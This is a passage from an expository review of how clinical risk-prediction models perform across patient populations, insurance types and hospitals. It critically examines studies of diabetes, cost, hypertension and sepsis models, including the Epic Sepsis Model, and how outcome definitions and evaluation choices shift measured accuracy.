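| | Standard care | Cost-constrained care | Delayed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23,705 | 22,822 | 18,626 |
| Mean age | 58.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
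| New diabetes diagnoses | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Sensitivity | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |

Sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points lower for patients with delayed care than for those with standard care. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, but a smaller share of the future cases with delayed care reached the common threshold, as with the youngest patients in the Boston sepsis study. Patients with delayed care were also 13 years younger on average, and a model that uses age will tend to give younger patients lower scores even if their records are complete. Age may therefore explain part of the gap.

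The 9.4-point difference in sensitivity is also less certain than the preprint's intervals suggest. The percentages imply about 140 new diagnoses in the standard-care group and 130 in the delayed-care group, so the difference is about 12 patients. A simple calculation from these numbers gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 21 points for the difference. The preprint's intervals for each group's sensitivity are less than a point either side, which is too narrow for so few cases. They may reflect only the variation between repeated runs.

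Zink and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving the model an indicator of whether a patient had standard care did not change the AUC and only slightly raised sensitivity in the delayed-care group. Adding patients' self-reported conditions raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between groups shrank greatly or disappeared.

This suggests that patients can supply much of what their records lack. But some of the gain may have come from people who already had diabetes. The study excluded people with diabetes in their records, but not those who only reported having it. The survey included type 2 diabetes, and the researchers say they added all the surveyed conditions to the model. A patient who reports diabetes and receives a code for it a year later would count as a correctly predicted new case. Identifying such patients would be useful for completing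 records, but it is much easier than predicting who will develop diabetes.

Zink and colleagues used recorded diagnoses as the outcome and could not check how many cases these missed. If patients with poor access developed diabetes but were not diagnosed, the study would count the model's failure to flag them as correct. The true gap in sensitivity could therefore be larger than the measured one.

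### Healthcare costs and test results as outcomes

Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

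That is true on average, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

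An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. More data of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. But they measured illness mainly from diagnoses in the records. If doctors also missed more illness in Black patients, the original disparity was larger than they reported.

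*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains that when an outcome depends on a test, developers often count untested patients as not having the disease. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, they miss more of that group's cases. For example, suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test a random 80% of the first group and a random 50% of the second. The records will show the disease in 16% of the first group and 10% of the second.

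Doctors tend to test the patients who seem most likely to be ill, so they find a larger share of the cases than random testing would. The cases they miss will mostly be in patients whose illness is hard to recognize. A risk model could be most useful for these patients, but if it correctly flags one of them, the flag counts as a false alarm in the evaluation because the patient's record shows no diagnosis.

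### An example in which recalibration misleads

Suppose half of obese patients have hypertension, regardless of where they live or their access to care. Doctors diagnose 85% of cases among patients with good access and 55% among those with poor access, and they never diagnose hypertension in someone who doesn't have it. The table compares two clinics with 2,000 obese patients each. At clinic A, 90% of these patients have good access, and at clinic B, 40% do.

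| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with good access | 1,800 | 800 |
| Patients with poor access | 200 | 1,200 |
| True cases of hypertension | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Diagnosed, good access | 765 | 340 |
| Diagnosed, poor access | 55 | 330 |
| All diagnosed cases | 820 (41%) | 670 (33.5%) |

The true risk for obese patients is 50% at both clinics, but a model trained on clinic A's records predicts 41%. Clinic B's records show a risk of only 33.5%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by 7.5 percentage points. If clinic B recalibrates the model to its own records, the prediction falls to 33.5%, and the error grows from 9 points to 16.5. The model will then look perfectly calibrated in any later test that uses the same kind of records.

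Clinic B cannot detect the mistake from its diagnosis codes, because the recorded frequency is the true frequency multiplied by the share of cases that doctors diagnose. A figure of 33.5% could mean that half the patients have hypertension and doctors diagnose about two-thirds of them, or that just over a third have it and doctors diagnose nearly all of them. Recalibration would bring the prediction closer to the truth only if the true risk were below 37.25%, halfway between the two predictions. That would require doctors at clinic B to diagnose at least 90% of cases.

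Adding the unrecorded cause as a predictor would do harm here, although it solved the problem in the earlier example with two income groups. A model given each patient's access to care would predict a risk of 42.5% for obese patients with good access and 27.5% for those with poor access. Its predictions would match the records at both clinics exactly, which a developer might take as proof that the model works in new populations. But patients with poor access, whom doctors already overlook, would get much lower scores than other patients with the same true risk.

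The choice of model can affect future records. If clinic B offers home blood pressure monitors to patients with a predicted risk above 40%, all its obese patients qualify under the original model and none do under the recalibrated one. With the recalibrated model, fewer patients would have their blood pressure measured, and doctors would diagnose fewer cases.

Whether 33.5% is wrong depends on what the model is for. An insurer forecasting how many members will be diagnosed next year needs the recorded frequency, but a clinic looking for undiagnosed hypertension needs the true frequency. The clinic could estimate it by measuring blood pressure in a random sample of its patients, including those who rarely come in.

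## What differs between insurance populations, and do models transfer between them?

US hospitals record each patient's insurance for billing. Medical records rarely include income, so researchers often use insurance type in its place. It is a rough substitute because each type has its own eligibility rules, and the members differ in age and health as well as income.

| Insurance | Who has it |
|---|---|
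| Medicare (federal) | Nearly everyone aged 65 and over, and younger people with long-term disabilities or kidney failure |
| Medicaid (federal and state) | People with low incomes, including many children, pregnant women and disabled people |
| Commercial | Mostly working-age people and their families, usually through an employer |
| None | Mostly working-age adults who do not qualify for Medicaid, cannot afford commercial insurance or have not signed up |

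Some people have both Medicare and Medicaid.

Two studies of people with opioid prescriptions show how much the age mix can differ between insurance populations. In *Using machine learning to predict risk of incident opioid use disorder*, 81% of the 361,527 Medicare patients were 65 or over, and 25.5% had qualified through disability. *Predicting overdose among individuals prescribed opioids using routinely collected healthcare utilization data* (Sun, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) covered 5.3 million members of a commercial insurer, of whom 3% were over 65. Being 18 to 25 was one of the strongest predictors of an overdose in that study, but this age group is rare in Medicare.

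Medicaid members are younger still, and many soon lose coverage. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (Patel, Baum and Basu, 2024) describes 30.6 million people who joined Medicaid in 26 states and Washington, DC, and did not also have Medicare. Among those whose income was known, 78% were below the poverty line. Of the whole group, 43% were under 18, and 24.6% lost coverage within 12 months. An insurer's data come from claims, the bills that hospitals and doctors send it, so a member's record stops when coverage ends.

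Developers often exclude people with gaps in coverage because their claims are incomplete. *Use of Claims Data to Screen for Functional Limitations Among Medicare Beneficiaries* excluded anyone without continuous enrolment and anyone in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. These exclusions make the claims data more complete, but developers then have no data on how the model performs for people who move in and out of coverage.

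### What insurance causes and what it signals

The best evidence on the effects of insurance itself comes from Oregon. In 2008 the state could not afford to give Medicaid to all the low-income adults who wanted it, so it held a lottery. Winning did not depend on health or income, so researchers could measure the effect of coverage by comparing winners with losers. Coverage raised emergency department visits by about 40% over 18 months. After two years it had also increased diabetes diagnoses and the use of diabetes drugs, but blood sugar, measured blood pressure and hypertension diagnoses had not changed significantly. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest improvements in health.

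Insurance and insurers' rules can change both the predictors in a patient's record and the outcome a model predicts, even if the patient's health stays the same. *An Updated Mortality and Community Discharge Prognostic Model for Older Adults* presents a model that predicts whether patients in skilled nursing facilities will die or go home, using data from traditional Medicare, which pays a fee for each service. According to the paper, the predictions may not apply to Medicare Advantage, where insurers can deny prior authorization for care, offer a narrower choice of facilities and pay for shorter stays.

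Other differences between insurance groups have little to do with coverage. For example, Medicare patients die more often than commercially insured patients mainly because they are older.

### Errors by insurance type within a hospital

*Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019) describes two models trained on the text of clinical notes. One predicted death in hospital, using data from 25,879 intensive care stays in Boston. The other predicted readmission within 30 days for 3,202 psychiatric patients at a New England hospital.

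The intensive care model made more errors for publicly insured patients than for privately insured ones, while the psychiatry model made more for the privately insured. Both differences were statistically significant, and in both settings the group with more errors also had the outcome more often. The higher outcome rate alone could explain the extra errors, as in the example of hospitals A and B. Chen and colleagues did not report AUC or calibration by insurance type, so their results do not show that either model was worse for one group.

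They suggest that notes work better for patients who use a care setting regularly, and give publicly insured intensive care patients as an example, but those patients had the higher error rate.

Later work tested models that detect disease on chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, found that the models' sensitivity differed by insurance type, among other characteristics. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 such models on data from two US hospitals. They compared Medicare, Medicaid and privately insured patients within each hospital and found that the AUC differed significantly between these groups in 59 of the models.

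Age may explain the differences in AUC between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the Medicare X-rays, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients in the same age band, none of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUC between insurance groups. However, splitting the patients by age made the groups smaller, and a typical test could then detect only differences of about 0.11 or more, so smaller differences could remain.

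### Moving a model between two Medicaid programmes

Each state sets many of its own Medicaid rules, so Medicaid populations can differ considerably between states. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model from Washington state would work in Virginia, using data on 20,744 Washington members and 28,901 Virginia members in programmes for high-risk patients. The average age was 38 in both states. The main outcome, any emergency visit or hospital stay in the next 12 months, occurred in 9.4% of the Washington members and 25.6% of the Virginia members.

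They compared nine methods, of which three matter most here:

- The source-only model was a logistic regression trained on 14,520 Washington members.
- The target-only model was a logistic regression trained on 2,023 Virginia members.
- The combined model weighted the predictions of seven models, including the first two. To choose the weights, it used the outcomes of another 18,208 Virginia members.

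| AUC in Virginia | Source-only | Target-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit or hospital stay | 0.725 | 0.628 | 0.728 |
| Emergency visit only | 0.657 | 0.708 | 0.708 |

On the main outcome, the Washington model did as well as the combined model and much better than the model trained in Virginia. But it did worse than the combined model on hospital stays alone (0.590 against 0.649) and was the worst of the three on emergency visits alone. Basu and colleagues describe these results as consistent with one another, but the Virginia model did better than the Washington model on emergency visits and much worse on the main outcome.

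The emergency-visit figures are easier to trust than those from the main analysis, where the Washington model had a reported sensitivity of 56.5%, a specificity of 76.7% and a positive predictive value of 82.6%. With an outcome frequency of 25.6%, that sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of only 45%. A value of 82.6% would require about 66% of the test patients to have had the outcome. The main results may therefore come from a different group of patients than the paper describes.

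The calibration results are also odd. Before recalibration, the Washington model's predictions differed from the observed risks by an average of 74.4 percentage points. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the lower outcome frequency in Washington, which would make the model underestimate risk in Virginia. But predictions can't be below zero, so underestimating a risk of 25.6% cannot produce an average error of more than 25.6 points. An error of 74.4 points would result if the model gave almost everyone in Virginia a risk close to 100%.

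The two states' records were not comparable. The paper's summary of the patients shows no emergency visits or hospital stays in the previous year for anyone in the Washington group, and no medications for anyone in the Virginia group. Neither is believable for thousands of high-risk patients, so the data were probably missing. A model cannot learn how earlier emergency visits affect risk if its training data contain none. Basu and colleagues say they found no systematic differences in missing data, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

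Missing data may also exaggerate the difference in health between the two groups. Hypertension was recorded for 2.3% of the Washington group and 11.4% of the Virginia group, and mental health disorders for 2.5% and 17.9%. Some of the difference may be real, but the study cannot show how much.

The results therefore do not show that an imported model is as good as one adapted to local patients. The combined model also had far more Virginia data than the target-only model, and the main comparison did not include a simple model trained on all available Virginia patients.

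Another model's AUC fell only slightly when it was applied in a second state. *Opportunities for opioid overdose prediction* (Allen and Cerdá, 2022) discusses a model that Lo-Ciganic and colleagues developed to predict overdoses over three months among Medicaid members in Pennsylvania. Its AUC was 0.841 in Pennsylvania for 2013 to 2016, 0.828 in Pennsylvania for 2017 and 2018, and 0.817 in Arizona. Everyone in the study had an opioid prescription, which probably made the two populations more alike. Allen and Cerdá do not report calibration, so the predicted probabilities could still have been wrong in Arizona.

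### From Medicaid to commercial insurance

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, trained models on Florida Medicaid members and tested them on members of Louisiana Blue Cross Blue Shield, a commercial insurer. The models predict whether a network's electronic records capture at least 30% of a patient's care, as measured by insurance claims.

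| | Florida Medicaid, training | Louisiana commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,462 | 14,567 |
| Mean age | 47.0 years | 45.1 years |
| Mean BMI | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Mean systolic pressure | 128 mmHg | 125 mmHg |
| Recorded hypertension | 43.2% | 13.4% |
| Recorded type 2 diabetes | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| Recorded flu vaccination | 4.5% | 0% |
| Recorded Pap smear | 0.7% | 23.4% |

The patients were similar in age, but recorded hypertension was three times as common in the Medicaid group. Treatment could explain why average blood pressure differed by only 4 mmHg, but some hypertension cases may also be missing from the Louisiana records. Those records are clearly incomplete in other ways, because they show no flu vaccinations among 14,567 adults, some of whom must have had one.

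With all the predictors, the AUC in Florida was 0.77 for XGBoost and 0.75 for logistic regression. In Louisiana, both were between 0.74 and 0.76. XGBoost's specificity also hardly changed (0.72 and 0.71), but logistic regression's fell from 0.68 to 0.41, so it wrongly classified 59% of the incomplete records in Louisiana as complete, compared with 32% in Florida. The AUC did not reflect this problem, which a new threshold might have fixed.

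The study's two populations differed in state, record network and years of data as well as insurance, so it does not isolate the effect of moving from Medicaid to commercial insurance. It does show that a model can rank patients almost as well in a very different insurance population and still need adjustment.

A model trained on claims may also have to work with hospital records. *PANCDetect*, a model for early detection of pancreatic cancer, was less accurate on records from two other sources than on claims like those it was trained on. For predictions six months ahead, its AUC was 0.793 in one source, a Florida network, and 0.711 in the other. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to differences in coding, missing data, age and how people seek care.

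Many models are never tested externally. *Prediction Models for Future High-Need High-Cost Healthcare Use* reviewed 60 studies of models that predict which patients will need the most care. Only 15 of the studies developed a model and tested it externally, and another five validated an existing model.

### Do social data improve Medicaid models?

If Medicaid membership stands for poverty and poor living conditions, data on those conditions might improve a model. Patel and colleagues tested this with a random sample of 10 million of their 30.6 million Medicaid members. Their models predicted emergency visits and hospital stays that good primary care might have prevented or replaced. They added predictors in stages:

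| Predictors | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, diagnoses, treatment | 0.699 | 0.717 |
| Plus amount of past care and its trend | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| Plus social data on the county | 0.755 | 0.793 |
| Plus social data on the person | 0.757 | 0.795 |

Data on past care improved the models far more than social data did. County-level social data raised XGBoost's AUC by 0.010, perhaps because XGBoost can detect combinations such as polluted air and lung disease. Social data on individuals added almost nothing more, but they were incomplete. Income was missing for 46% of people, whether they spoke English was missing for 85%, and the data did not cover whether they had enough food or stable housing.

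Patel and colleagues emphasize that their best model identified about three times as many of the patients who went on to have such a visit as a standard model did. Sensitivity rose from 3.4% to 11.3%, so the best model still missed almost nine in ten of these patients. Part of the gain also comes from switching from logistic regression to XGBoost.

The study's training and test patients came from the same states and years. It therefore cannot show whether social data would help a model stay accurate in a new state, where a proxy for hidden confounders could be most useful.

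### Should insurance type be a predictor?

Insurance type can provide useful information about circumstances missing from the record. In Patel and colleagues' best model, a patient's estimated chance of losing Medicaid was among the most important predictors. But insurance type can add little when the other data are rich. Adding age, race, sex and insurance type together raised the AUC of Chen and colleagues' intensive care model from 0.84 to 0.85.

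The link between Medicaid membership and risk may change over time, because governments change who qualifies. Washington State opened Medicaid to more low-income adults in 2014, and Virginia did so in 2019. Suppose a state's programme covers disabled people, who have a 40% risk of a hospital stay, and other poor adults, who have a 15% risk. If 60% of members are disabled, the average risk is 30%. If the state then admits more poor adults and the disabled share falls to 20%, the average risk falls to 20%, although nobody's own risk has changed. A model trained before the change that uses Medicaid membership but has no data on disability would still predict 30%.

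The meaning of insurance type also depends on the country. South Korea has a separate category, Medical Aid, for people with low incomes, so insurance type is a more direct sign of poverty there. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, a Korean study of low blood sodium in older people, uses insurance type to compare AUC and calibration between income groups.

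A more serious problem arises when the outcome depends on access to care, as recorded hypertension did at clinics A and B. People make fewer emergency visits when they are uninsured, so a model that predicts visits with insurance status as an input will tend to give them lower scores than equally sick people with coverage. The problem is less serious when the outcome is death.

Removing insurance type does not solve this problem, because other predictors reveal much of the same information. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) trained a model that predicted patients' insurance from their X-rays with an AUC of 0.70, probably because the images show signs of age. Omitting a social variable can even make predictions worse for a disadvantaged group. When Patel and colleagues removed race from their model, its sensitivity for Black patients fell.

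The choice of outcome therefore matters more than whether insurance type is a predictor. A standard Medicaid cost model underestimated costs for Black patients and overestimated them for White patients, by $11 to $46 per person per month. Patel and colleagues' model reduced these errors to between $5 and $25. But it still predicted costs instead of health needs, the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues identified.

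Where insurance type does help, the reason a person is covered may be more informative than the name of the insurer. *Application of machine learning approaches to administrative claims data* (MacKay, Stubna and colleagues, 2021) used many predictors of death and complications after hospital admission, including whether Medicare patients had qualified through disability or kidney failure. Disability and kidney failure also exist outside Medicare, so a model for other patients could use them directly. MacKay and colleagues tested their model only on Medicare patients from a later year, and it performed about as well as before.

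## Why do models lose accuracy between hospitals, and when do they not?

A model usually ranks patients slightly worse at a new hospital, but the loss varies widely. *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay et al., 2023) reviewed 355 studies of machine-learning models that predict death, sepsis and other emergencies in intensive care. Only 39 of the models had been externally validated. On average, the AUC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in 39% of cases, rose by more than 0.05 in 9%, and changed little in the remaining half or so. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.14.

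Nearly 80% of the 39 studies used one or both of the US databases MIMIC and eICU, so the average may not hold elsewhere. The review compared only AUCs, so it does not show whether calibration changed.

### Patients, treatment, measurement and definitions

A sepsis model can easily rank the many emergency department patients with minor problems below the seriously ill, but in intensive care nearly everyone is seriously ill. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluated a locally trained version of the Epic Sepsis Model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The same model would therefore score worse at a hospital with more intensive care patients. Individual predictors can also stop being useful. *Service-Specific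 Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, within one hospital, 95% of the variables examined were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care.

Treatment differs between hospitals even when patients are similar. One example is the use of vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. In the data behind *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), 43% of intensive care patients in Berlin received them, compared with 13% in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Nearly the same share were on ventilators (35% and 33%). A normal blood pressure is less reassuring when a drug is maintaining it, so a model given only the reading may underestimate risk where doctors use vasopressors more.

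Measurement covers which tests staff perform and when. Doctors often measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, in patients who may be in shock. At one Boston hospital, they measured it on the first day for 63% of intensive care patients who never went on to need vasopressors, compared with 10% at a hospital group in Memphis. A lactate test is therefore a much stronger sign of a doctor's concern in Memphis than in Boston.

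Hospitals and researchers also define outcomes differently. At Mass General Brigham, the researchers compared the same model's scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases among 198,494 visits and stays | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

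The gap of 0.09 between the first and last definitions is more than twice the average loss in Rockenschaub and colleagues' review, although the patients and the model were the same throughout.

### Testing habits as predictors

Doctors order tests when they are worried, so knowing that a test took place can predict an outcome even without its result. To examine this, researchers used the Boston and Memphis records to build logistic regressions that predicted, up to 12 hours ahead, which patients would start vasopressors. One set of predictors contained age and the results of 30 vital signs and laboratory tests. The other recorded only whether staff had taken a measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at any time.

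Within each group of patients, models that used both test results and testing habits did best, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.89 for predictions four hours ahead. In Boston, testing habits alone gave about the same AUC as test results for predictions up to six hours ahead. But the Boston model that used only testing habits often did no better than chance on Memphis patients.

Adding testing habits to test results also made the Boston model worse in Memphis, where it did better than the model based on results alone in only 2 of 24 comparisons. The habits were much more useful when models were moved between the intensive care units and ordinary wards of the Memphis group. The combined models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons there, probably because the staff shared routines.

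The researchers then trained a model on both sets of predictors but ignored the testing habits when making predictions. For models trained in Boston, this consistently worked better in Memphis than using both sets. It often worked better than a model trained without the testing habits.

Confounding can explain why. A doctor's concern leads both to more tests and to a decision to give vasopressors. The researchers had filled in missing results with normal values, so every abnormal result came from a patient someone had chosen to test. If a model is trained only on results, the coefficient for a result includes some of the effect of the doctor's concern. Including testing as a separate predictor during training makes the coefficient better reflect the patient's biology. The Boston model trained on results alone learned an implausible relationship between average blood pressure and risk. With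 testing habits included, it learned that lower pressure means higher risk, as doctors would expect.

This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers tried it only after seeing their first results, and it did not clearly help models trained in Memphis. Ignoring some of a model's predictors also changes its probabilities, so the model would need recalibration.

### An X-ray model that recognized the hospital

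*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that a model can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

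| Training images | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, largely because it could tell the hospitals apart. Its AUC was only 0.733 on images from the NIH alone and 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone.

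At these frequencies, about 73% of the patient pairs behind the AUC for the mixed data consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A rule that ignores everything in the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all those pairs right. The 25% of pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half, so the rule's AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

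A neural network can easily follow such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of an image, and it was right for 30,436 of 30,450 images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The clues included the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

To test the explanation, they created training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as on test data from the two hospitals. When 9% had pneumonia at one hospital and 1% at the other, the AUC rose on mixed data from those hospitals but not in Indiana.

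The model's AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was similar to its AUC within Mount Sinai, so the fall from 0.931 does not show that it was worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. The Indiana estimate is imprecise, however, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

The models trained at a single hospital provide better evidence of a real loss. When models trained at the NIH or Mount Sinai were tested at the other hospital, their AUCs fell by 0.055 and 0.085, and mixing hospitals cannot explain that. Differences in labelling may explain some of it. The NIH and Mount Sinai used different computer programs to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, while people read the reports in Indiana.

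### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells record software to more than half of US hospitals. It developed the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

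In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were using. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the 38,455 stays they examined at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

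Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported. The company argued that:

- the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, and suited a team that wanted to check many patients;
- the researchers had not done the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model;
- the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

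A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would have missed more than 67% of cases and left the AUC unchanged. The alerts could have helped the 183 patients, though only about one in 38 flagged stays involved one of them. The point about tuning is stronger, because the study did not test the model the way Epic said hospitals should use it.

Epic's AUC and Michigan's also differ because the two evaluations defined sepsis differently and counted different alerts. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), the researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and disregarded alerts that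 came after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

Timing matters because the first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its measured accuracy could have come from flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. In a separate evaluation at UCHealth, a five-hospital system, the model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. The fall to 0.63 reflects a new hospital, a new definition and a stricter timing rule, and no one has measured how much each contributed.

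University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study that used the same approach to compare nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Their explanation is plausible because a higher frequency of sepsis alone would not reduce the AUC. But hospitals that treat more cancer also tend to have sicker patients in other ways, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

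### The current Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems that had all retrained it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
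| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity at 60% sensitivity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. The performance of both versions varied considerably between sites. The new version did better at the two systems where more sepsis began in the emergency department than at the others. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large specialist centres, where sepsis often develops later in a complicated stay.

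A given score means little on its own. A threshold of 14 flagged 60% of cases in Michigan, while at Emory a threshold of 37 flagged the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its cases.

The last row of the table shows an effect of measurement. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without the results of a standard blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get them. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count result. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory.

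Alerts may also have influenced the outcome. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as a case only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. This would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, but the old version had already been producing alerts.

Two other evaluations avoided the problem because clinicians did not see the scores. At Mass General Brigham, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 for the general version, which had no local training. The general version can therefore rank patients well at new hospitals, at least by this measure. It is unclear how much local training helps, because none of these studies compared the retrained and general versions on the same patients.

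The evidence is mixed on whether the new version detects sepsis before doctors do. In Wong and colleagues' study, counting only scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion reduced the AUC by at most 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, counting only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

### How the evaluation method changes the score

A sepsis model may produce hundreds of scores during one stay, and researchers have to decide which of them to count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* compared three common methods:

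- Continuous evaluation counts every hourly score and asks whether sepsis began within a set period, here six hours.
- Fixed-horizon evaluation counts one score per patient, taken a set number of hours before sepsis began.
- Peak-score evaluation counts each patient's highest score.

Patients without sepsis have no onset time from which to count back. Researchers can count back from the end of the stay instead, or match each of these patients to one with sepsis and use the same number of hours after admission. If they use the end of the stay, fixed-horizon evaluation becomes easier, because it compares patients who are about to develop sepsis with patients who are about to leave and are usually stable.

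The study applied neural networks trained on the Boston data to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. With continuous evaluation and no matching, the AUC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin, a loss of 0.17. Matching lowered the Boston AUC by 0.06 and hardly changed the Berlin AUC, so the loss shrank to 0.11. With fixed-horizon evaluation, the loss was more than 0.23 without matching and roughly 0.1 with it. The measured loss for the same model between the same two cities therefore varied more than twofold depending on the method.

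Even the smaller loss comes partly from differing definitions of sepsis. The Berlin data had no records of cultures, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. About a quarter of the Boston sepsis cases would not have met that requirement.

The difference in false alarms was still large. With the threshold set for 80% sensitivity, patients without sepsis triggered 0.25 alarms per hour in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced these rates to 0.06 and 0.14, or about one alarm every 17 hours in Boston and every 7 hours in Berlin.

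Peak scores tend to be higher in longer stays by chance, because a longer stay produces more scores from which the highest is taken. In Berlin, scores were counted only until sepsis began, so patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high peak. Matching raised the AUC there by 0.08.

In Tuttle and colleagues' study, differences in length of stay probably had the opposite effect. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert, while those with sepsis stayed 6.8 days. For patients with sepsis, the researchers counted only the peak in the eight hours before sepsis began, which excluded earlier false alerts.

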